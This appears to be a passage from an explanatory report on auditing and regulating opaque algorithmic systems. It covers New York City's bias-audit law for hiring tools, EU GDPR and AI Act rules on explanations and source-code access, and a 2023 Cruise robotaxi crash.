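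Most of the evidence on the sepsis model would still not meet the standard for drugs, because it concerns accuracy rather than whether patients do better. In 2022, Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues published a randomised trial from MetroHealth's emergency department that came closer to that standard. Patients got antibiotics sooner when doctors and pharmacists saw alerts from the model's first version. A mediocre predictor can evidently be useful if the right people respond to it, though one trial in one department is weak evidence about the other hospitals.

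### American rules on disclosure and testing

Since the start of 2025, federal rules have required developers of certified records software to tell users how the predictive tools they supply were built, trained and validated. Certification is voluntary, but it brings advantages in federal programmes. These disclosures, called "model cards", would have helped answer Singh's question about what the first version had learned to predict, but the rules do not require anyone to carry out an outside test.

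The federal health IT office, ASTP/ONC, proposed abolishing the cards on 22 December 2025 in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025). The office argued that the cards had no demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The proposal would also remove related risk-management duties. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the cards to a nutrition label in a letter about the proposal. Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification* advises developers to keep their disclosures in place unless the rule becomes final.

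The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, addresses opacity more directly. A 2016 statute exempts software that advises clinicians from device regulation only if they can independently review the basis of its recommendations. A tool that they cannot review may therefore need evidence of safety and effectiveness before sale, which resembles IEEE's rule that testing should make up for logic that cannot be inspected. FDA guidance from 2022 treated sepsis alarms as devices, and in 2024 the agency authorised one, Sepsis ImmunoScore. The FDA also lets makers of AI devices get advance approval for planned updates if they specify how they will test the changes, which partly addresses the concern about changing software. In January 2026 the agency relaxed its guidance for some advisory tools.

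Neither the disclosure rule nor the FDA requires hospitals to test a model on their own patients. In a 2025 study of American hospitals that used predictive models, Paige Nong and colleagues found that 61 per cent had checked them for accuracy on local data and 44 per cent had checked them for bias.

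## New York City's compulsory bias audits for hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 forbids employers to use certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The city council passed the law in November 2021, and enforcement began on 5 July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

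The law requires auditors to test a tool's outputs but does not require anyone to disclose its logic. Unlike IEEE's rule, it does not require anyone to ask first whether the logic can be inspected. A vendor with a formula as simple as Idaho's could keep it secret indefinitely, as long as its customers publish test results every year.

### Which tools and which auditors

New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) applies to software that produces a score, classification or recommendation and substantially assists or replaces human judgement in screening people for jobs or promotions. The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, narrowed this definition. A tool now counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.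 If an employer gave the software's score 30 per cent of the weight, a written test 30 per cent and an interview 40 per cent, the tool would be outside the law, even though its score would decide many close cases. Canada's directive, by contrast, covers software that merely assists an official.

An auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The city keeps no list of approved auditors, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). A vendor may commission an audit of its own product and pass the results to its customers, but the employer remains responsible for ensuring that the tool is audited. Auditors who depend on vendors for repeat business have some incentive to report favorable results, which the rules do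 not address.

The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website, giving the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group and the results. At least ten business days before using a tool, it must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will use the tool and what characteristics the tool will assess. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one.

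The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year.

### The impact ratio

The audit must report results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by each combination of the two. The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the tool moves forward. The impact ratio compares this rate with that of the most selected group:

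impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 24 of 80 women. The selection rates are 0.40 and 0.30, so the impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75.

Under long-standing guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law, a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The city did not make this rule of thumb a requirement, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, although it might break other laws against discrimination.

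A ratio of 0.75 from 180 applicants is weak evidence. If the tool were equally likely to select men and women, chance alone would produce a gap of ten percentage points or more, in either direction, about one time in six. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio runs from roughly 0.50 to 1.13, so the tool might select women half as often as men, or slightly more often than men. With ten times as many applicants and the same selection rates, chance would produce such a gap only about once in 100,000 times. But the interval would still run from 0.66 to 0.85, so the true ratio could be above or below 0.8.

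When a group is small, a single selection can change its impact ratio a lot. In a worked example from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, for a ratio of 0.789. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. No other ratio in the example is below 0.8, but an auditor could omit this group's ratio because the rules allow that for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. The summary must still give the group's size and selection rate, so a reader could calculate the ratio.

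For tools that give scores, auditors replace the selection rate with the share of each group scoring above the median of all applicants. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this measure cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores differences elsewhere in the range of scores. For example, if 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the ratio of the two groups' shares is 1. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers and all of them are men, no woman gets an interview.

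The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool picks good employees. Software that chose applicants at random would score close to 1 in a large enough sample. Because the ratio doesn't account for how well people would have done the job, it can conflict with the error-based measures in the COMPAS dispute. The required tests don't cover age or disability.

### An audit as a hypothesis test

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, use the New York law to argue that an audit works like a statistical hypothesis test. The auditor begins with a presumption and gives it up only if the evidence against it is strong enough. They write the requirement as a function g and say that a tool complies if g is zero or less. If the city did make four-fifths its pass mark, the function would be

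g = 0.8 − true impact ratio

where the true ratio is the one the tool would produce over a very large number of applicants.

If the auditor presumes that the tool complies, the tool passes unless the auditor can show convincingly that g is above zero. If the auditor presumes that the tool does not comply, the employer must show convincingly that it does. The sample of 180 applicants is not convincing in either direction, because its interval extends well above and below 0.8. The same tool would therefore pass under the first presumption and fail under the second.

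An auditor who presumes compliance can fail a tool that complies (a false positive) or pass one that does not (a false negative). The usual approach is to fix the highest acceptable rate of false positives, often 5 per cent, and then choose the test that catches the most non-compliant tools. That can still leave many false negatives. Suppose a tool's true selection rates are 40 per cent for men and 30 per cent for women, and the auditor tests for any difference. With 100 men and 80 women, a test with a 5 per cent false positive rate would miss the difference about seven times in ten.

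If auditors presume compliance, employers also benefit from providing very little data, since a small sample is rarely enough to disprove compliance. The city's rules set no minimum period for the data, although the department says an audit should explain any limits. Cen and Alur point out that presuming noncompliance would reward employers for providing more data.

New York's rules require auditors to use records of real candidates unless there are too few for a "statistically significant" audit, in which case they may use test data, which can include invented applicants. The rules do not specify the presumption against which significance should be tested. A significant result can only be evidence against a presumption, so if an auditor presumes that a tool is fair, and it is, collecting more records will not normally produce one. Read literally, the rule would let an employer using such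 a tool claim indefinitely that it had too few real records. The department has set no standard for significance and leaves the decision to the auditor.

Testing many groups also makes a fair tool more likely to fail an audit by chance, a problem Cen and Alur acknowledge but do not solve. The city's full breakdown has 14 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity. Suppose an auditor compares the group with the highest selection rate to each of the other 13, with a 5 per cent false positive rate each time. If the comparisons were independent, a fair tool would fail at least one about half the time.

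### What more access would add

An auditor can work from a table of past applicants and their results without running the tool. Cen and Alur argue that auditors should have at least black-box access, which would let them submit the same CV twice, changing only the applicant's first name, and see whether the score changed. Historical records cannot isolate a cause in this way, because the men and women who applied may have differed in experience, qualifications and other ways.

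Cen and Alur reached this minimum by comparing four things an auditor might see: the training data, the training procedure, the model's structure without its learned parameters, and the finished model. Many different models can come from the same data, procedure or structure, so only the finished model provides firm evidence of how the tool in use behaves. Black-box access is the weakest access to that model, which helps protect trade secrets and personal data. It also lets auditors use the same test on different kinds of software, and run it before launch or on cases that have not yet arisen.

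Cen and Alur add that software suits this kind of test better than people do, because a hiring manager who knows about an audit can behave differently during it. But a vendor could also cheat, by giving the auditor a version that behaves better than the one its customers use. Cen and Alur list this kind of manipulation as an open problem.

How much more access an auditor needs depends on the question. To measure selection rates, she needs the tool's outputs and a realistic set of applicants, and the code would add little. Checking whether a model has "unlearned" someone's data may require more access. Knowing the general form of a model can also save effort, as it did with the bank's loan formula.

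Access to the training procedure can expose a questionable choice before it does much harm. Cen and Alur give the example of Facebook's news feed, which in about 2017 gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. This amplified emotional content, and the company did not detect the problem until 2019.

Cen and Alur concede that black-box tests cannot reveal a developer's intentions, which matter in much of American law, or whether the developer followed good practice. They also say the tests may not show how to fix a fault or whether the tool treated a particular person unreasonably. Stephen Casper and colleagues have argued that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits.

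### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits and notices from 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Wright and colleagues then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers, and ended up with 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

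These low numbers do not prove that the other employers broke the law. An employer might not use such software, might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, might have sent its notices by email, or might have posted the documents where nobody could find them. It might also be unaware of the law, still looking for an auditor, or withholding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". They could count the employers that had complied but could not tell how many were required to. Of the 26 employers that answered their survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

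Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but these audits may not be representative because employers don't publish every result. In a companion study, auditors told Lara Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Some said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also learned of one employer that had taken down an audit containing ratios below 0.8. Withholding an audit may cost an employer less than publishing it, because a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more than the city's fines.

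### Gaps in the published audits

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. Of these, 53 per cent contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier result because an audit can contain 20 or more ratios, so half of all audits can contain a low ratio even if only a small share of ratios are low. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone.

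In 83 per cent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing, and the city does not let auditors infer it. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has a known applicants, of whom the tool selected s, and another x applicants are of unknown group, then

s/(a + x) ≤ group's selection rate ≤ (s + x)/(a + x)

Suppose 20 more people had applied in the earlier example without stating their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's rate would be 24/100 and the ratio 0.60. If it selected them all, the rate would be 44/100 and the ratio 1.10.

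By this method, 70 per cent of the published ratios could actually be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the missing applicants probably do not all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the known ones, the figure fell to 28 per cent.

About 16 per cent of the audit reports used test data, and in some cases the auditor had produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the audit contained no evidence about the tool. Audits based on real candidates could also mislead, because the rules let employers pool their records. A company can post an audit based almost entirely on other companies' applicants, even if it sets a different cut-off score from theirs. Hospitals had the same difficulty with the sepsis model's thresholds.

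Both research teams recommended a central public collection of audits. Wright and colleagues also wanted the law to cover any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight an employer says it gives the result.

### The Comptroller's audit and the changes of 2026

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective". The city department that enforces the law had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that the department knew it lacked technical expertise but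 did not consistently ask the city's technology office for help.

The department relied mostly on complaints and received only two in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an IT vendor's article. One reason for the low number may be that three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's 311 helpline never reached the department. Another may be that the department asks people who complain to name the tool, but employers' notices do not have to name it.

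The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, DLA Piper reports. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and have them demonstrate their tools. Seeing a tool work, instead of reading a summary, could help officials decide whether the law covers it.

When Gerchick and colleagues published in June 2025, they knew of no enforcement action under the law. Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) describes a department with more money and staff and an early focus on algorithmic decisions under its new commissioner, Sam Levine. New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees, but it does not change the audit requirement.

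Federal policy has moved in the opposite direction. In June the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines containing the four-fifths rule rest on an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law. National Law Review reported that the EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive parts of those guidelines and projected final action for November. The EEOC (2026) also proposed abolishing the workforce report from which New York takes its race and sex categories, so the city may have to write its own definitions.

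A low impact ratio can still expose an employer to liability under state law. In December 2025 New York State wrote into its human rights law that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effect, even without intent to discriminate. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* warns that employers risk liability if they keep using a tool after data show such an effect, unless they can justify it as necessary for the job. Employers therefore have reason both to fix a biased tool and to avoid publishing the audit that revealed the bias.

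Cunningham and Witt write that from October 2027, Connecticut employers will have to tell applicants a hiring tool's trade name, its purpose and the data it uses, but will not need a bias audit. Legislators dropped an earlier proposal that would have made employers state the main reasons for an adverse decision.

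## European Union law: explanations, documentation and source code as a last resort

Since 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has let people in the European Union whom a computer turns down demand information about the computer's logic, a right that rejected job applicants in Connecticut lack. The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for companies that build or use certain systems and lets public authorities examine documents, data and, as a last resort, source code. Most of those duties do not apply yet, because the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2027 or later.

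### A phone contract for ten euros a month

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit as too poor. The Court of Justice of the EU sets out these facts in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), identifying her only as CK.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic of the check. The agency went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her more. It had already told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and had sent her a score that showed very good credit, but neither explained the refusal. In October 2019 a federal court ruled that the agency had infringed the GDPR. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, rejected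 her request to do so on the ground that the agency had done enough, although the agency had told her nothing new.

CK sued again, and a Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to disclose to her. The expert listed her personal data, the formula, the value the formula gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. So that she could check that this information was genuine, the expert also wanted a list of scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, whether the GDPR required the agency to disclose this much.

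### Why a formula is not an explanation

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when software alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. This right can apply to a credit agency's score even when the agency's client makes the final decision. In a 2023 case about the German agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that a score is itself an automated decision if the client "draws strongly" on it, according to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

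In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a company cannot comply merely by sending a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation. It also cannot refuse on the ground that the calculation is too complicated. This is stricter than IEEE's rule, under which a system too complex to inspect may qualify for testing instead.

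The court suggested that, in a case like CK's, it might be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. A company can produce one by changing the inputs and running the model again, even if nobody understands the model's parameters.

However, a company can usually choose among several true counterfactuals. In the earlier example, the bank's formula gave an applicant 84 points when she needed 100. She would have got the loan with 8,000 more in income, 5,400 less in debt or two more years at her address. Only the last would reveal that the bank penalises people for moving house, and a bank that expected a dispute would have reason to mention her income instead. A counterfactual also does not describe the data behind the model, so it would not have exposed Idaho's faulty records.

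CK got only part of what was on the expert's list. She can see her own data and have mistakes corrected, and the agency must explain why its actual check contradicted the favourable score it sent her. But the court gave her no automatic right to the formula or to other people's scores, so she may have to rely on someone else to verify the explanation.

### Who judges a trade secret

Austrian law had, as a rule, denied people access to their data when access would compromise a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the disputed material to the regulator or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see.

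IEEE's rule left open who decides whether a system's logic can be made available. Under this ruling, the company can object that it cannot, but the regulator or court decides whether the objection succeeds. The regulator or court can also act as IEEE's "public interest steward" and compare the explanation with the real calculation, though it may need outside help, as the Vienna court did.

The procedure is slow, and few people would pursue a dispute over a €10 phone contract for as long as CK did. The judgment came more than five years after CK had won in the federal court, and it sent the case back to Vienna for a decision.

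### Building and selling a credit scorer

CK could demand an explanation only after the refusal, but the AI Act imposes duties before a system reaches anyone, mostly for systems it classes as high-risk. These include safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems used for listed purposes such as hiring, policing and assessing people's creditworthiness. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the European Commission's draft guidelines say that human involvement does not affect classification, so a lender could not avoid the high-risk category by having an employee approve each refusal. New York's hiring law, by contrast, covers a tool only if its output dominates the decision.

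If a software company trains a neural network to score loan applicants and sells it to a bank, the company is the provider under the Act and the bank is the deployer. Throughout the system's life, the provider has to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. One such risk is that the network underrates recent immigrants because they have short credit histories. Before selling the network, the provider must test it against measures and thresholds fixed in advance. The provider chooses the pass mark itself, but must do so before seeing the results.

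The provider also has to examine its training data for gaps and bias. Checking for ethnic bias requires knowing applicants' ethnicity, and the GDPR tightly restricts the use of such data. The AI Act makes an exception where the data are strictly necessary for finding and correcting bias, if the company protects them and deletes them afterwards. The Omnibus extended this exception to deployers, so the bank could run its own check. The provider or the bank would still have to obtain the data, which auditors in New York often lacked.

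The provider records all this in technical documentation, which it must keep for ten years. This documentation covers the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the origin of the training data, and signed test reports. If the provider built its network on another company's model, that supplier must agree in writing to provide the necessary information and technical access. The Omnibus introduced fines for breaching this duty. IEEE's methods committee had worried about developers who build with components they do not understand, and the duty gives those developers a right to ask their suppliers for information.

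The system must log events automatically, and both companies must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act does not require a credit scorer's log to contain reasons, so a log without them might satisfy the Act but fall short of level 4 on IEEE 7001's scale for accident investigators.

The provider must also give the bank instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its limitations and how to interpret its output. Whether the provider of an unreadable network can meet this last requirement depends on what "interpret" means. The bank can interpret a score without knowing how the network calculated it if it knows, for example, that 8 per cent of applicants with that score failed to repay. But the bank could not explain why a particular applicant got that score.

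The human oversight requirement has the same problem. The provider must design the system so that the bank's staff can understand its limits and override it, but an employee who sees only a number has little basis for deciding when to do so. The Act also requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without setting a minimum, much as Canada's directive requires testing without a pass mark.

### From the provider's signature to the bank's customers

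Before sale, somebody must confirm that the system meets these requirements, a step called conformity assessment. The provider of a credit scorer does this itself. It checks its own procedures and documentation, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, which also appears on toys and electrical goods. Among systems for the listed purposes, only biometric ones, such as facial recognition, may need an assessment by an independent "notified body". Systems in regulated products follow the procedure for the product, which often involves such a body.

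The provider then registers the system in a public EU database, with a short description of its inputs and operating logic. The bank must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and tell applicants that it uses the system. Before first use, it must also assess the system's likely effects on fundamental rights and notify the authorities of the results. Most private companies are exempt from that assessment, but lenders that score individuals are not.

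After selling a system, the provider must collect data on how it performs and report serious incidents. The Commission was going to prescribe a template for the monitoring plan, but under the Omnibus it will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2027. For a credit-scoring system, repayment data will cover only the applicants the bank accepted.

The table shows who could see what once the rules apply.

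| Material | Bank | Authority | Refused applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for use | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the public database |
| Logs | Those under its control | On request | No general right |
| Technical documentation | No general right | On request | No |
| Training and test data | No general right | Where necessary | No |
| Source code | No general right | As a last resort | No |

### When an authority may demand source code

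National market surveillance authorities will enforce most of these rules. For a system that a bank uses in lending, the authority is normally the country's financial supervisor, according to the commentary *The EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act* (Pehlivan, Forg and Valcke, 2024). The authority can demand the documentation and, where necessary, full access to the provider's training and testing data.

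Source code is harder to get, because paragraph 13 of *Article 74* requires the authority to give reasons for its request and meet two conditions. The code must be necessary to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, data and logging. The authority must also have exhausted testing, auditing and other checks based on the provider's data and documentation, or found them insufficient. Confidentiality rules apply to anything it obtains.

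Suppose a supervisor hears complaints that the scorer turns down recent immigrants who could afford their loans. The provider's test reports give only the overall accuracy, so the supervisor obtains the test data and analyses recent immigrants separately. It finds that the network misjudged them three times as often as it misjudged other applicants. The supervisor may already have enough evidence to act, and the code would add little. But if the same application got different scores on different days, even though the documentation ruled this out, tests would confirm the fault without locating it, and the supervisor would have a good argument for seeing the code.

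Paragraph 13 mentions only "source code", which in a learned system may be a short program for training and running the network. Most of what the network has learned is in its parameters. Elsewhere, the Act lets notified bodies examine an AI system's trained models, "including its relevant parameters", as a last resort. An authority that asked for the parameters under paragraph 13 might therefore face a dispute over whether they count as source code.

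The Omnibus gave a more explicit power to the AI Office, a part of the Commission that will supervise certain systems, including many that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Office can order companies to provide "access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems". But the limits on source code also apply to the Office, and it does not supervise systems that banks provide for their own financial services.

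### Testing first or inspection first

IEEE's rule has the opposite order, with testing as the fallback. There are good arguments for both.

By leaving source code until last, the EU directs authorities first to where faults often are. An authority under the AI Act could start by requesting records like those behind Idaho's formula, and the Michigan researchers did not need Epic's formula to find out how many sepsis cases its model missed. Starting with tests also protects companies from unnecessary disclosure, which matters because an authority cannot make leaked code secret again.

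But tests can miss rare failures, and software can behave differently during a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars met American emissions limits in the laboratory because their software detected the test and turned the pollution controls up. Better testing exposed the cheating when researchers measured exhaust on the road, but by then the cars had been on sale for years. This points to a weakness in the Act's second condition. An authority can demand the code once tests have proved insufficient, but a test that misses a fault gives the same result as a test of a sound system.

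Testing first is also wasteful when the system is a simple formula, as the long dispute over COMPAS suggests. A supervisor who had to try every other check before seeing a weighted sum would take longer and learn less.

The two orders may differ less than their wording suggests. The AI Act's technical documentation must describe the system's general logic, so an authority has some account of it from the start. If the system is a short formula, the authority could fairly object to any description that left out the weights. If it is a neural network, an authority that followed IEEE's order and received everything would still soon have to start testing. The orders differ most for systems that are readable but long, such as a program with thousands of handwritten rules. A summary of such a program can hide an error that an expert would find in the code.

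### Reasons for a refusal that a person signs

The GDPR's right to information about a system's logic applies most clearly to fully automated decisions. If a loan officer weighs an applicant's score with other evidence and then refuses her, the bank may argue that the right does not apply. Article 86 of the AI Act covers such cases. It entitles a person to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

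She makes her request to the bank, not the software company. The bank must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This right covers more decisions than the GDPR's but may reveal less about each. For example, the bank might describe the system's role by telling her that a low score counted heavily against her, and add that her income was also a concern, without explaining why the score was low.

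The bank may not know why either. It has the provider's instructions but no general right to the technical documentation, so it would have to negotiate for more in its contract. Article 86 has no procedure for handling trade secrets. A court might apply the procedure from CK's case, but it would first have to decide that the right under Article 86 extends to the score's logic.

Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the right, so CK would still rely on the GDPR.

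### What applies in December 2026

The AI Act has a staggered timetable. These are the main dates after the Omnibus.

| Date | Rules that begin to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, except the duties for high-risk systems |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on systems that make sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material |
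| 2 December 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk systems, including credit scorers and hiring software |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products |

The duties for credit scorers and hiring software were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were late. So in December 2026, a provider does not yet have to prepare the risk assessment, documentation or logs for a credit scorer, but a refused applicant can use the GDPR.

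Articles 74 and 86 have formally applied since August 2026, because the Omnibus did not change their wording or start date. But both depend on the category of high-risk systems, and the article that defines it does not apply until December 2027. It is therefore doubtful whether an applicant can yet demand an explanation under Article 86, or whether an authority can yet demand a credit scorer's code under Article 74.

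Many systems may remain exempt even after that. A high-risk system that is on the market before its deadline doesn't have to comply unless its design changes significantly. The Omnibus clarified that this exemption covers a whole type and model. If the provider sold its scorer to one bank in November 2027, it could keep selling the same version to others without meeting the new requirements. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030, but private lenders' systems have no final date. This gives companies a reason to launch early and then leave a system unchanged, even when a better design is available. Canada's directive has a similar gap for older systems.

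The Omnibus also changed how bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality regulators, get the documents that the Act requires. Under the original Act, they could ask companies directly. They must now go through the market surveillance authority, which has to respond without undue delay. They keep any powers they have under other laws, so the effect will vary between countries.

### One harmonised standard so far

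Requirements such as "appropriate" accuracy leave a provider unsure how much testing is enough. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the details. If a provider follows a standard that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that its system complies with the legal requirements the standard covers. The presumption is rebuttable, but the burden of showing a breach shifts to the authority.

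The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for these standards in May 2023. The bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and a later one. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists one harmonised standard as published and the rest as still in development. The published standard is EN 18286, which the two bodies adopted in July. It took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

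EN 18286 covers quality management, or how a company organises, controls and documents its work. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) promotes it as a standard that "changes everything". It will help companies show that they have proper procedures, but a company with excellent procedures can still sell an inaccurate credit scorer. The standards on risk management and logging are more directly relevant to opaque systems, but both are still drafts. CEN and CENELEC sent the risk management draft, *AI Risk Management* (2026), to their members for comment in May 2026.

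To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to publish certain standards without a final vote if the consultation went well. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they would then leave comments from that consultation for the next version. They might therefore publish a weak test for bias even after a reviewer had pointed out the weakness. The law firm CMS reports that critics expected the smaller drafting groups and shortened steps to weaken consensus, and that some drafters feared serious harm to standardisation. Supporters replied that the consultation remained open to everyone and the measures were temporary.

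The European Ombudsman has also questioned the Commission about how transparent and inclusive the drafting is. The Commission answered that it reviews each finished standard before giving it legal effect. That review can catch a standard that contradicts the Act, but it comes after the drafters have made most of the technical choices.

### The dispute over self-assessment

For credit scorers and most other listed systems, the provider assesses its own compliance whether or not a standard exists. In 2021, while the Act was still a proposal, the EU's data protection authorities called for outside assessment of high-risk systems in general before sale. The same year, the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius criticised the reliance on standards, arguing that much of the real rule-making would take place in private standards bodies with little experience of fundamental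 rights. If they were right, providers will assess themselves against criteria that their own industry helped to write.

The Commission defended internal checks in 2021 by arguing that few people yet knew how to audit AI, and that such checks, combined with strong enforcement after sale, would be reasonable at such an early stage. The final Act repeats part of this argument and limits outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". A provider that breaks the rules for high-risk systems risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, far more than New York can impose on an employer.

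Outside assessment is useful only if the assessors are competent and have reason to be strict. Independent auditors in New York sometimes relied on randomly generated scores, which gives some support to the Commission's position. Notified bodies are private organisations paid by the companies they assess.

But the defence depends on strong enforcement, and countries had been slow to set up their authorities, which was one reason for the Omnibus. Until those authorities have enough skilled staff, providers risk little by falsely declaring conformity. The public can do little to help detect false declarations because a European provider's technical documentation stays confidential, whereas Canadian departments publish their completed questionnaires, flaws included.

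A provider can also exempt its own system from most of the high-risk duties if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk despite serving a listed purpose, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. Credit-scoring systems cannot qualify because they profile individuals, but some hiring and education software can. The provider must still register the system and document its reasoning. Before the Omnibus, the public register would have included a short summary of that reasoning, but now only authorities that request the reasoning can read it.

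## Automated vehicles: driving records, crash data and safety cases

Regulators already oversee driverless taxis in roughly the way the EU's AI Act intends for credit-scoring systems. They rely on tests, records and the company's own documents, and make little use of source code. A 2023 crash in San Francisco shows how little they might have learned from the code.

### A crash without a software failure

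On the evening of 2 October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, set off from a traffic light beside a Nissan with a human driver. A woman was crossing ahead of them against the signal. She had cleared the robotaxi's lane when oncoming traffic stopped her in front of the Nissan. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi ran her over and stopped. It then pulled towards the side of the road, dragging her 20 feet underneath it.

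In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the safety engineer Koopman (2024) reconstructed the events from two reports that Cruise commissioned. Times are in seconds before or after the robotaxi hit the pedestrian.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.7 | The software predicts that she will cross the robotaxi's lane, and the car keeps accelerating |
| −4.8 | Its predicted paths for her and the Nissan are consistent with a collision, but it does not check for one |
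| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.8 | She enters the robotaxi's lane; braking at once would have avoided her |
| −0.3 | The software correctly classifies her as a pedestrian for the last time |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software registers a side impact |
| 1.8 | The car stops, then starts moving again about a twentieth of a second later |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

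The engineers who investigated for Cruise found no hardware or software failure. The car accelerated towards the crossing because a learned model predicted that the pedestrian would be out of the way in time. It drove on after the crash because its designers wanted it to get out of traffic after a collision, which is usually safer. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software neither classified nor tracked them. The car stopped only because a wheel was slipping, and might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

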